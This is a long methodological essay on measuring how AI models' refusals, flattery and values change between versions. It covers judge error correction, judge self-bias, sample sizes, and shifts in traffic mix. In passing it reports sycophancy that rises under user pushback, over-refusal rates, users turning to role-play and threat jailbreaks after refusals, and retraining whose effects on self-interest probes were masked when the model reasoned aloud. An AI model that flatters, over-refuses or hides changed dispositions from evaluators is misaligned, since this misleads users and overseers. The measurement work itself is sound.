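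Human raters scored every reply from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), which produced 82,256 ratings. When they gave a 1, they also flagged whether the reply was a "default refusal", a generic statement such as "I can't help with that". This is close to the narrowest rule in the landlord example. The percentages below are shares of ratings, calculated from the paper's counts. (Its printed refusal percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Omni do not match those counts.)

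| Older and newer model | Default refusals | Not at all harmful, all ratings | Not at all harmful, without default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 80.8% → 73.4% | 48.2% → 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 89.3% → 80.9% | 87.8% → 80.6% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 37.6% → 45.1% | 36.3% → 44.6% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 43.9% → 43.5% |

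The newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer default refusals, and the newer Qwen model gave more. Different people rated the two generations, but the drop for GPT is too large to be explained by the change in raters. The group that flagged almost nothing from GPT-5 flagged 40% of the ratings for Qwen Omni.

GPT-5 may still not have given attackers what they wanted. Raters judged nearly three-quarters of its replies not at all harmful, and OpenAI had trained it to redirect, which the default-refusal flag probably misses. Ford and colleagues did not record how much of each request the replies fulfilled, so we can't tell from their data how much of the fall in refusals is due to redirection.

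They argue that harmfulness scores must be read alongside refusal rates, because every refusal gets the lowest harm score and a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. For example, the newer Qwen model looks almost 5 points safer when all ratings are included, but the difference disappears when default refusals are excluded. The newer model refused more often and was no less harmful when it answered.

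For GPT, the adjustment turns a 7-point fall in harmless ratings into a 25-point rise. This rise exaggerates the improvement, because GPT-4o's remaining replies are only those where it didn't refuse, probably to the more deceptive prompts, whereas GPT-5's cover nearly the whole set. Neither column shows the severity of the harm. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while "very" and "extremely" harmful together fell from 9.4% to 5.5%.

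By Ford and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o refused most in the first generation and Qwen Omni in the second. So they seem to be wrong that the Claude models refused most in both generations, and that this explains those models' low harm scores. Even with default refusals excluded, Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked the least harmful of the older models.

The study used fixed prompts rather than usage data, so a change in the mix of requests can't explain the results. But the researchers reached the models through their developers' APIs, which hide any moderation layers, so they couldn't tell whether a change came from the model or from one of those layers. The rates also don't show how often models refuse in ordinary use. GPT-4o's default refusals made up 62.8% of the ratings in this study, but it refused in only 4.2% of its replies in Kireyev's sample of general traffic.

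## Measurement error, noise and the smallest change that can be detected

Developers who count refusals, values or flattery usually rely on a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose 5% of an old version's replies are flattering, and the judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 replies, it catches 40 of the 50 flattering ones and wrongly flags about 47 of the other 950. The recorded rate is 8.75% instead of 5%, and more than half of the flagged replies are not flattering.

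Suppose the new version flatters as often as the old one but uses more exclamation marks, which the judge tends to mistake for flattery. If the judge's false alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%, the recorded rate of flattery rises to 10.65%.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier notation, where Q is the recorded rate, s the judge's sensitivity (80% here) and f its false-alarm rate, the true rate is

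R = (Q − f) / (s − f)

This gives (8.75 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 5% for the old version and (10.65 − 7)/(80 − 7) = 5% for the new one.

To estimate s and f, a developer needs a sample of conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. Human labels are expensive, but estimating the error rates once and reusing them for every later version would, in this example, be worse than making no correction. With the old false-alarm rate, the new version's corrected rate is (10.65 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 7.5%, so a spurious rise of 1.9 points becomes one of 2.5. Dividing by s − f magnifies any error in f, especially if the judge is poor.

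*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go with real models. Language models judged whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly, and their judgements were checked against answer keys. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Flattery has no answer key, so a developer who made the same mistake when measuring it would probably never find out.

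Sensitivity and false alarms therefore need a separate check for each version, and this takes more human labels than one might expect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

Var(R) ≈ [Q(1 − Q)/n + (1 − R)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + R² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of conversations that the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people label as innocent and flattering. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 of the old version's conversations and people label 1,000 others, 50 of them as flattering. The corrected rate is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.0 points. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, the false-alarm rate. If both versions had samples of this size, the developer could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more.

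The 1,000 human labels alone would give 5% plus or minus 1.4 points, so for rare behaviour the Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than the labels it relies on. A newer method, PPI++, avoids this by starting from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusting it by a fraction of the gap between the judge's rate on all the conversations and its rate on the labelled ones. The fraction shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor. In the example, this would reduce the margin of error to about 1.1 points. PPI++ was also the only method that got the direction right in Fiedler's biology test, though it put Gemma about 14 points ahead instead of 4.8. It seems the better choice for comparing versions, provided that each version has its own labelled sample.

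### Does a constant bias cancel?

A developer might hope to skip all this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change. The algebra partly supports him. If s and f are the same for both versions,

Q_new − Q_old = (s − f) · (R_new − R_old)

The measured rate will stay the same if the model hasn't changed, and will move in the right direction but by the wrong amount if it has. If the true rate of flattery rises from 5% to 9%, the judge in the example records a rise from 8.75% to 11.75%, which is 3 points instead of 4. The relative error is larger, because the true rate grew by 80% and the recorded rate by only 34%.

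The argument fails if the errors differ between versions, as they did with the exclamation marks. This seriously limits the argument, because new versions nearly always write differently. The errors can also depend on the subject. If a judge often misclassifies condolences as flattery and more bereaved people start using the product, its average false-alarm rate will rise even though neither the judge nor the model has changed. Kaplan also makes an exception for changes that consist entirely of behaviour the judge cannot detect. For example, a model might learn to praise the one good paragraph of a bad essay and not mention the rest. If the judge never classifies this as flattery, it will record no change however common the behaviour becomes.

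Kaplan's null test compared a model with itself, so both samples had the same style. The test therefore can't show that the judge's errors cancel between versions, although Kaplan also claims that it demonstrates this directly. The judge in the opening example would pass the same test, recording 8.75% both times, and would still be wrong about the new version. Only labelled samples from both versions can show whether the errors match, and even these may miss a small mismatch. For example, Fiedler's two models were almost tied in mathematics, and he found no clear difference in how well Mistral Large judged them, yet Mistral Large's raw labels put Gemma behind by 4.6 points.

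### A judge from the family it judges

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both judge and subject in Anthropic's July 2026 study of values. The models' reported positions are close to the average conversation, between 0.08 and 0.24 standard deviations away. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since with about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each position is roughly 0.003. But a larger sample doesn't reduce a judge's bias, and if Sonnet 4.6 reads its own prose slightly differently from other models' prose, that could produce differences of this size.

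There is good evidence that judges can favour answers from their own model family, though favouritism is hard to separate from merit. A Qwen model may prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. To separate the two, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families judge the same pairs of answers. They then compared how each family's answers did with their own family's judge and with the other three. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families' answers did better with their own family's judge, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

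In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that self-preference disappeared in a blind test where models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which have no prose style. The two results are compatible if judges respond mainly to style. The bias also varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges, which conflicts with the lift that Awuni and colleagues found for Llama.

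These experiments measured which answers a judge prefers or scores highly, whereas Anthropic's judge marked whether a value was present. Anthropic's three models were also all Claude models, so a bias towards the whole family would largely cancel. Sonnet 4.6 could still be biased when labelling its own replies. For instance, it might label phrases as encouraging more readily if it would use them itself. Anthropic did find that Sonnet 4.6 looked warmer than the other two models, but either this bias or a real difference in warmth could explain that result.

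Anthropic checked its labels by manual review and by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, according to The Decoder. The translations can show whether the labels depend on the language, but not whether they depend on which Claude model wrote the reply. A better test would be to have another developer's model relabel a few thousand conversations from each version and see whether the differences between versions persist. Anthropic could run an open-weight model on its own servers to avoid sending private conversations to a competitor.

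### Keeping the judge comparable

The simplest precaution is to freeze the judge by using the same model snapshot, instructions and settings to evaluate both versions. This prevents changes in the judge from being mistaken for changes in the model. It doesn't prevent the problem with the exclamation marks, which occurred even though the judge stayed the same.

A second judge from another developer guards against family bias. If the two judges disagree about whether flattery rose, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative because both may mistake exclamation marks for flattery.

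Human labels can expose an error that both judges share, particularly if the labellers don't know which version wrote each reply. But labellers also disagree with each other. Two trained annotators in a study by Awuni and colleagues chose between the answers in 400 pairs, and agreed on only 66.5% of them. The labelled sample also has to resemble the rest of the traffic. If staff are allowed to read only the conversations that users have chosen to share, the judge's error rates on those may not apply to the others.

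Developers eventually replace their judges, and this can change the recorded rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the new judge in the example still catches 80% of flattery but wrongly flags only 3% of replies without flattery. The recorded rate for an unchanged model falls from 8.75% to 6.85%. Before extending the trend, the developer therefore has to relabel the old conversations with the new judge and check that judge against the same human labels. Kaplan advises keeping every reply for this purpose. Where privacy rules require deletion, the developer can instead run both judges on the same new conversations for a few weeks and measure the difference between their recorded rates.

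### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Even with a perfect judge, two samples from the same version will differ by chance. Kaplan's remedy comes from laboratory practice, where a technician checks a scale against itself and against known weights before trusting it. He tried this on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using questions written for the purpose and a standard set of harmful requests. One group of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether a model would decline resources or powers it didn't need for its task, a dimension Kaplan calls self-interest.

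In the null test, every model answered every question twice. The test compared the two sets of answers for 40 combinations of model, training and settings. The two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. In this set-up, a 3-point difference between two versions would therefore be very little evidence that the model's behaviour had changed.

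To create the known doses, he trained copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often these copies gave the aligned answer on self-interest, compared with copies trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
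| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning mode) | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse. Measurements of the model's internal activations also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose, so the training had changed the model even where its answers looked normal. In a further experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) hid roughly four-fifths of the change at 75% harmful advice. Kaplan can't yet explain this. One possibility is that the training data contained no reasoning and so mainly altered how the model answers directly.

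Developers who analyse usage data should separate conversations by reasoning setting. If a developer switches reasoning off by default to save money, the recorded behaviour could change sharply without any new training.

Kaplan also estimated how much of the noise came from the judge. When the judge scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and he attributes only 2% to 16% of the variability in his self-interest comparisons to the judge. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so he recommends improving precision by adding questions rather than by using a better judge. This is right about random noise, but rescoring can't detect a consistent mistake, such as treating every exclamation mark as flattery, because the judge would repeat it each time.

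Kaplan reported how large a change he could have missed where he found none. His bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the bound was 2.9 points in either direction. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, it was 9.2 points. Neither result was statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that little had changed.

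The study used artificial probes and deliberate retraining, and no usage data. Two other models rated the probes 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Kaplan could also ask both copies of a model the same question, which makes a comparison more precise but isn't possible with ordinary usage records. His precision figures therefore don't apply to deployed models, but the checks can still be used. A developer can run a null test by comparing two random halves of one version's users. It can then compare two ordinary weeks of the same version, which adds the effects of changing users and software. To test a known dose, it can replace 2% of the innocent replies in a sample with deliberately flattering ones. The judge in the example should then record a rise of about 1.4 points.

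### How many conversations?

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors. A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 larger for the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power). For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed from each version is

n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

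Detecting a fall in flattery from 9% to 8% takes about 12,200 conversations per version. Detecting a rise in a rare, serious behaviour from 10 to 15 per 100,000 conversations takes about 784,000 per version, even though the rate has gone up by half. Samples of that size would contain only about 78 cases from the old version and 118 from the new one.

These figures assume a perfect judge. With the judge from the opening example, and the same error rates for both versions, the first comparison needs about 28,000 conversations per version. Judge errors increase the required sample far more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other conversations. Among 100,000 conversations, it would flag 8 of the 10 real cases and about 100 conversations without the behaviour. The second comparison would then need about 10.8 million conversations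 per version. For rare behaviour, a developer would do better to have people or a second judge review everything the first judge flags.

### Repeated users

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, which they aren't if the same people keep coming back. A man who asks about his failing marriage every evening for a month provides 30 conversations but much less than 30 conversations' worth of evidence. If each user contributes k conversations and ρ is the correlation between two conversations from the same user, the required sample grows by a factor of about

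1 + (k − 1) · ρ

If each user has five conversations and the correlation is 0.2, both figures invented for illustration, the factor is 1.8, which raises the 12,200 conversations to about 22,000. With 50 conversations per user, the factor would be 10.8. Kaplan had the same problem with his paraphrases, which multiplied the variance of some comparisons by as much as three.

His solution was to resample whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when computing confidence intervals. The equivalent for usage data is to resample whole users. A developer could also keep just one conversation per user, but this would measure the rate for the average user instead of the average conversation, and the two will differ if heavy users receive more flattery.

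### Many values and many weeks

At a 5% significance level, 5% of tests on unchanged behaviour will raise a false alarm. If a developer tests all 339 of Anthropic's values after a release that changed none of them, it should expect about 17 apparently significant changes, any of which would be easy to explain with a plausible story.

The strictest solution divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) below about 0.00015. The sample needed to detect a fall from 9% to 8% then grows from 12,200 to about 33,000. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Awuni and colleagues used for their four families, is more lenient. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts that result and all those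 ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted changes should be false, which suits a developer who wants a list of values to investigate.

With very large samples, many of the differences a developer can detect will be real but too small to be of interest. For example, with 103,000 independent conversations per model, a developer could detect a difference of about 0.4 percentage points in how often a value appears, if it appears in 10% of conversations. The size of each change therefore matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

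Checking every week also increases the number of tests. A developer that compares two fresh samples each week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding each week's conversations to a growing sample and testing again raises the risk less, but the chance of a false alarm still reaches about 19% after ten looks. It is therefore a mistake to stop at the first significant result and announce a change. If the developer plans ten looks in advance, it can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a p-value of about 0.01 at each. It can also respond to a weekly alarm by drawing a new sample of conversations and testing that one value again.

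## How a change in users or tasks can look like a change in the model

The old and new versions of a model rarely receive the same requests, so a developer can misread the effect of a release even with a perfect judge and a very large sample. The overall rate of bad behaviour can even rise when the new version behaves better on every kind of request.

### A rate that rises while the model improves

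In an invented example, a developer divides conversations into requests for personal advice and everything else, then counts instances of flattery in the months before and after a release.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that ask for advice | 10% | 25% |
| Flattery in advice | 25% | 20% |
| Flattery elsewhere | 8% | 7% |
| Flattery overall | 9.7% | 10.25% |

The overall rate is 0.10 × 25 + 0.90 × 8 = 9.7 for the old version and 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 7 = 10.25 for the new one. The new version flatters less in both kinds of conversation, but the overall rate rises by 0.55 points because advice, where both versions flatter most, has grown from a tenth of the traffic to a quarter. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

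Each cause's contribution depends, as before, on which month's mix the developer holds fixed. The change in the model contributes 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × (−1) = −2.00 points with the new month's mix and 0.10 × (−5) + 0.90 × (−1) = −1.40 points with the old month's mix.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a decomposition that takes the average of the two. It multiplies each change in share by the average of the two versions' rates, and each change in rate by the average of the two months' shares:

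R(new, 2) − R(old, 1) = Σ_x [p_2(x) − p_1(x)] · [b_old(x) + b_new(x)]/2 + Σ_x [b_new(x) − b_old(x)] · [p_1(x) + p_2(x)]/2

The first sum is the mix effect and the second is the behaviour effect. In percentage points, the example gives:

| | Mix effect | Behaviour effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | +15 × 0.225 = +3.375 | −5 × 0.175 = −0.875 |
| Everything else | −15 × 0.075 = −1.125 | −1 × 0.825 = −0.825 |
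| Total | +2.25 | −1.70 |

The shift towards advice added 2.25 points and the new version's better behaviour subtracted 1.70, which gives the rise of 0.55. The averaging is only a convention, and a developer who wants to know how the release affected its current users should quote −2.00 instead.

The decomposition can also show a change that is not visible in the overall rate. With 10,000 conversations in each month, the 95% margin of error on the overall rise is about 0.83 points, so the developer would probably report that nothing had changed. The margin on the behaviour effect is about 0.86 points, so the estimated effect of −1.70 points is clearly below zero.

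These results depend on how the categories are defined. "Advice" might cover careers, where both versions flatter 10% of the time, and relationships, where both flatter 40% of the time. If advice is split evenly between the two, the rate is 25%, as it was for the old version. If relationships then shrink to a third of advice, the rate falls to 20% with no change in the model. The developer would then have mistaken a mix effect, the −0.875 points in the table, for better behaviour.

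### A fixed model whose refusals tripled

Real traffic can shift enough to cause large errors. In the WildChat records that Kireyev analysed, the public chatbot ran one fixed snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 to March 2024. The snapshot's refusal rate for opening messages with some moderation risk rose from 8.4% in the first month to 25.4% in the last. The sampling settings also stayed the same, so the rise most likely came from a change in the requests.

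Kireyev's analysis supports this. His statistical model predicted refusals from each request's text and risk score, and adding the date hardly improved the predictions. This suggests that the requests had changed but the deployed model's response to a given request had not. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the text of a request can reveal roughly when someone wrote it. But a few dozen persistent users could have raised the refusal rate a lot, since about 4,500 users sent the 36,410 conversations and 93% of conversations came from people who appeared more than once.

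If the chatbot's operator had switched to a new model in January, the rise would have looked like strong evidence that the new model was stricter.

### Why versions receive different traffic

When users can choose between models, different models can attract different users. Enthusiasts tend to switch to a new version first, and developers often reserve their most capable model for subscribers, who may bring it longer documents and harder questions. Even when two models are compared over the same week, differences in their behaviour may therefore come from differences in who uses them and for what.

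Some products select the model automatically. If a router sends quick factual questions to a small model and long, distressed messages to a larger one, the larger one will show more warmth even if both would answer any given message alike. Adjusting the router's threshold would then shift both models' rates of warmth, even if the developer had changed neither model.

New products draw some tasks away from old ones. The March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude, describes coding work moving out of Claude.ai, the company's chat product (Anthropic, 2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that since August 2025 the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% among developers using Anthropic's API. Coding tasks seldom call for comforting, so a chat product that loses them will probably look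 warmer. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports chat separately from Cowork, a newer product for handing over longer tasks, which makes this kind of migration easier to see.

The time of year can also change what people use a model for. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in coursework to winter holidays and also points to a wave of casual new users. According to PPC Land, some of them came after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. Coursework fell by 12 points in countries where students were on holiday and by 5 points where schools were in session. If it would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, they account for only about 2 points of the overall 7-point fall.

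If flattery were as common in personal conversations as it is in advice in the example above, and as rare in all other conversations as it is in the rest of that example, a 7-point rise in personal use would raise the old version's overall rate by about 1.2 points, which is enough to matter. The timing would also have made the cause hard to identify. The November sample was taken just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, according to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026). A difference in flattery between November and February could therefore have come from the new model, a school holiday or an advertising campaign.

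Usage also varies within a week. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reports from the June edition that personal use makes up nearly 50% of conversations at weekends and about 35% on weekdays. That difference of about 15 points is as large as the one in the invented example, so a developer should not compare the weekend before a release with the Monday after it.

Finally, the records can change even if users behave as before. Huang and colleagues sampled only Claude's free and Pro accounts. If a firm of consultants moves from Pro subscriptions to a company account that the developer isn't allowed to analyse, their work questions disappear from the sample, though they still ask them. A new privacy setting could also remove cautious users from the sample, and they may well ask different questions from everyone else.

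### Did Claude 3 Opus resist its users more?

A comparison in *Values in the Wild* shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of a model from those of its users. Huang and colleagues measured how often three Claude models strongly resisted the values a user expressed, which includes refusing a request. Claude 3 Opus did so in 9.5% of subjective conversations, about three times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more than four times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

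| | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% | 37.2% | 19.1% |
| Strong resistance, where there were user values | 4.7% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Strong resistance in creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance in software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

(The third row follows from the first two. The figures for 3.5 Sonnet in the last two rows come from a general sample in which it accounted for 91% of conversations.)

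People used Opus for different tasks. The most common in its sample was writing complete academic papers (17.2%), followed by creative writing (15.3%), and 62% of its conversations were subjective enough to study, compared with 43% for 3.7 Sonnet. Its users also expressed values more often, so it had more opportunities to resist them. Counting only conversations in which users expressed values narrows the gap in resistance rates, but Opus still resisted at least two and a half times as often as either Sonnet.

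Task makes a bigger difference. Huang and colleagues matched two kinds of task across the three models. Opus resisted less than the Sonnets in both, but in creative writing it strongly supported the user's values in 58.7% of conversations, compared with about 40% for the Sonnets. The researchers conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when task is held constant, which fits its enthusiasm in creative writing but not its resistance in either task.

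The matched figures are too limited to show that Opus was the more compliant model. Its sample contained only about 1,400 creative-writing conversations, and its difference from 3.5 Sonnet on these is barely larger than chance would produce. The figures do rule out reading the first row as evidence that Opus was more resistant on every kind of task. Creative writing contributed only about 1.2 of Opus's 9.5 points of resistance and software none, so nearly all the rest came from tasks that the researchers did not match. Requests for complete academic papers are a plausible source, since some must have come from students who wanted their coursework written for them.

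The privacy protections prevented the obvious next step, which was to reweight every task so that all three models had the same mix while also holding user values constant. The researchers could relate only two attributes of a conversation at a time, and they couldn't infer from separate totals how attributes combine. If users ask for academic papers in 170 of 1,000 conversations and the model resists in 95 of the 1,000, it may resist in more than half of the requests for papers or in none of them.

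Huang and colleagues sampled each model separately, so they could still relate task to resistance within each model. But their software also grouped the tasks separately for each model, so the categories differed. For example, Opus had a category called "Assist with software development and technical debugging", while 3.7 Sonnet had "Specialized software development and technical implementation assistance". The researchers had to match such categories by judgement, and even well-matched categories still differ in the tasks they contain. A developer that expects to compare versions should therefore give its tool the same fixed list of tasks for every version.

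### The same model in another language

In its July 2026 study of values, Anthropic found that Claude leans towards warmth most in Hindi and Arabic, where it uses more polite language and humour and affirms people's ideas more often. It leans towards rigor most in English and Russian, where it more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence. Anthropic suggests that someone asking about a business plan in Hindi could get a different impression of its quality from someone asking about the same plan in Russian.

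The study controlled for task, topic and the values users expressed, so as far as the labels can show, Hindi speakers asking for more encouragement doesn't fully explain these differences. Anthropic doesn't know what causes them. It has much less training data in some languages than in others, and the kind of writing in that data varies too. Conversational norms also differ across languages, so some of the variation may be appropriate.

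For a developer comparing versions, language is another part of the mix. An illustrative calculation shows how much it could matter. Say that a model's average warmth is 0.30 standard deviations above the mean in Hindi and 0.05 below it in all other languages combined. If a successful launch in India raises Hindi from 5% to 15% of conversations, average warmth rises by

(0.15 − 0.05) × [0.30 − (−0.05)] = 0.035 standard deviations

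This is small compared with the differences Anthropic found between models. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 and Opus 4.6 towards rigor by 0.10, a gap of 0.27. On these assumptions, Hindi's share would have to rise by 77 percentage points to produce a gap that size, so a change in the mix of languages alone is unlikely to be mistaken for a switch between these two models. But successive versions may differ by much less, and with samples as large as Anthropic's, a shift of 0.035 would be about eight times its standard error. A significance test would confirm that warmth had risen but would not show that the model was the same.

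Looking at several axes at once doesn't solve the problem. Claude in Arabic leans towards deference, warmth and brevity, as does Sonnet 4.6. Claude in English leans towards caution, rigor, depth and candor, as does Opus 4.7. If traffic moved from English to Arabic, an unchanged model's profile would shift in the same directions as if the developer had replaced Opus 4.7 with Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic avoided this in its comparison by sampling every language equally for each model. According to The Decoder, it also took all the conversations from the same two weeks of May 2026, so school terms and advertising campaigns can't explain the differences between models either. But users still chose which model to talk to. If people who want a sympathetic ear prefer Sonnet 4.6 in every language, sampling languages equally won't correct for that, and the controls will correct for it only where the judge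 can detect the preference in what those people write.

### When behaviour changes the mix

The mix of users and tasks can also change because of how the model behaves. Users may respond to a reply by giving up, rephrasing the request or moving to another model, and each of these changes which requests that version receives next.

The best evidence on this comes from Kireyev's study of how often a refusal makes a user stop. Comparing users who were refused with everyone else would mislead, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. Refusing some users at random would be ethically awkward, and impossible for a researcher who has only the records.

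Instead, he used the fact that chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils it. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contain an identically worded request for an episode based on the Disney film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone decides which users get a refusal, any difference in what users do next is due to the refusal.

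Few requests recur exactly, so Kireyev also had to compare similar ones. For each risky opening message, he recorded whether the first reply was a refusal and whether the user then sent another message. He used two kinds of statistical model to estimate how likely the refusal was and how likely the user was to continue, based on the request's text and risk score. He then combined the two to estimate how many refused users would have continued if the deployed model had complied.

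The data covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and traffic source, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In 7 of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other 6, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, followed by drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points for the next two GPT-4 Turbo releases.

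The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users refused by Koala-13B, an open chat model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users. But they were only about 3 points less likely to continue than similar users whom the model had not refused, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the apparent effect came from differences in what users had requested.

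The method assumes that nothing outside the text and the risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next move, which can't be tested with these records. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers writing in English, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary products. It varied even within GPT-4o, whose refusals lowered the continuation rate by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the sample selected for risk. Kireyev measured only whether people continued the conversation, not how many cancelled a subscription or never came back.

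Continuing a conversation after a refusal doesn't show that the user is content, since about 78% of the non-blank messages that followed pursued the refused request. One in five used jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats, compared with 6.5% after other replies.

These reactions can change the mix of messages within a single conversation. Suppose 1,000 people make risky requests, and 40% send a second message if the model complies but 27% do if it refuses, which is roughly the effect Kireyev found for the first GPT-4 Turbo release. If the old version refuses 100 of them, it receives 387 second messages, about 21 of which (5%) are attempts to get the refused content. If a stricter version refuses 300, it receives 361 second messages, about 63 of which (17%) are such attempts. The two versions therefore receive noticeably different second messages, even though the same people started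 with the same requests.

A developer who treated those second messages as an outside change in the mix, and adjusted for it, would remove part of the new version's own effect. Adjusting for pushback has the same problem, because a blunter version may provoke more of it, and in Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Comparing first replies avoids this, because the user writes the opening message before the version has done anything in that conversation.

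Looking only at first replies doesn't help when users switch models between conversations. Suppose users can choose between a strict new version, which refuses 60% of risky requests, and a lenient old one, which refuses 30%. Each receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them risky, so their overall refusal rates are 6% and 3%. Then the new version's refusals lead half of its users with risky requests to switch to the old one. The new version now refuses 30 of 950 requests, or 3.2%, and the old one refuses 45 of 1,050, or 4.3%. The stricter version now has the lower refusal rate, even though neither model has changed.

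## Statistical adjustment: comparing versions on similar requests

If two versions have received different requests, a developer can use statistics to estimate how they would have compared on the same ones. The usual methods are standardisation, regression, matching and weighting. They all assume that, once the developer has accounted for the recorded differences between requests, nothing else affects both which version a user gets and how that version responds. The developer can't confirm this from the records.

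### Standardisation and the choice of mix

Standardisation applies each version's rates for each type of request to the same mix of requests. In the earlier example, the old version flattered users in 25% of advice conversations and 8% of others, while the new version did so in 20% and 7%. Advice grew from 10% to 25% of conversations.

| Mix of requests | Old version | New version | Change in points |
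|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix (10% advice) | 9.7% | 8.3% | −1.4 |
| New mix (25% advice) | 12.25% | 10.25% | −2.0 |

Two of these rates are hypothetical. The new version never received the old mix of requests, but if it had, it would have flattered users in 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 7 = 8.3% of conversations. With 10,000 conversations in each month, the 95% margins of error on the two changes are about 0.8 and 1.0 percentage points, so both changes are clearly below zero.

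Both figures are right because they describe different groups of users. The fall of 1.4 points is the benefit the old month's users would have had from getting the new version early, while the fall of 2.0 points is the benefit present users would lose if the developer brought the old version back. The second is larger because the new version improved most on requests for advice, which are now more common.

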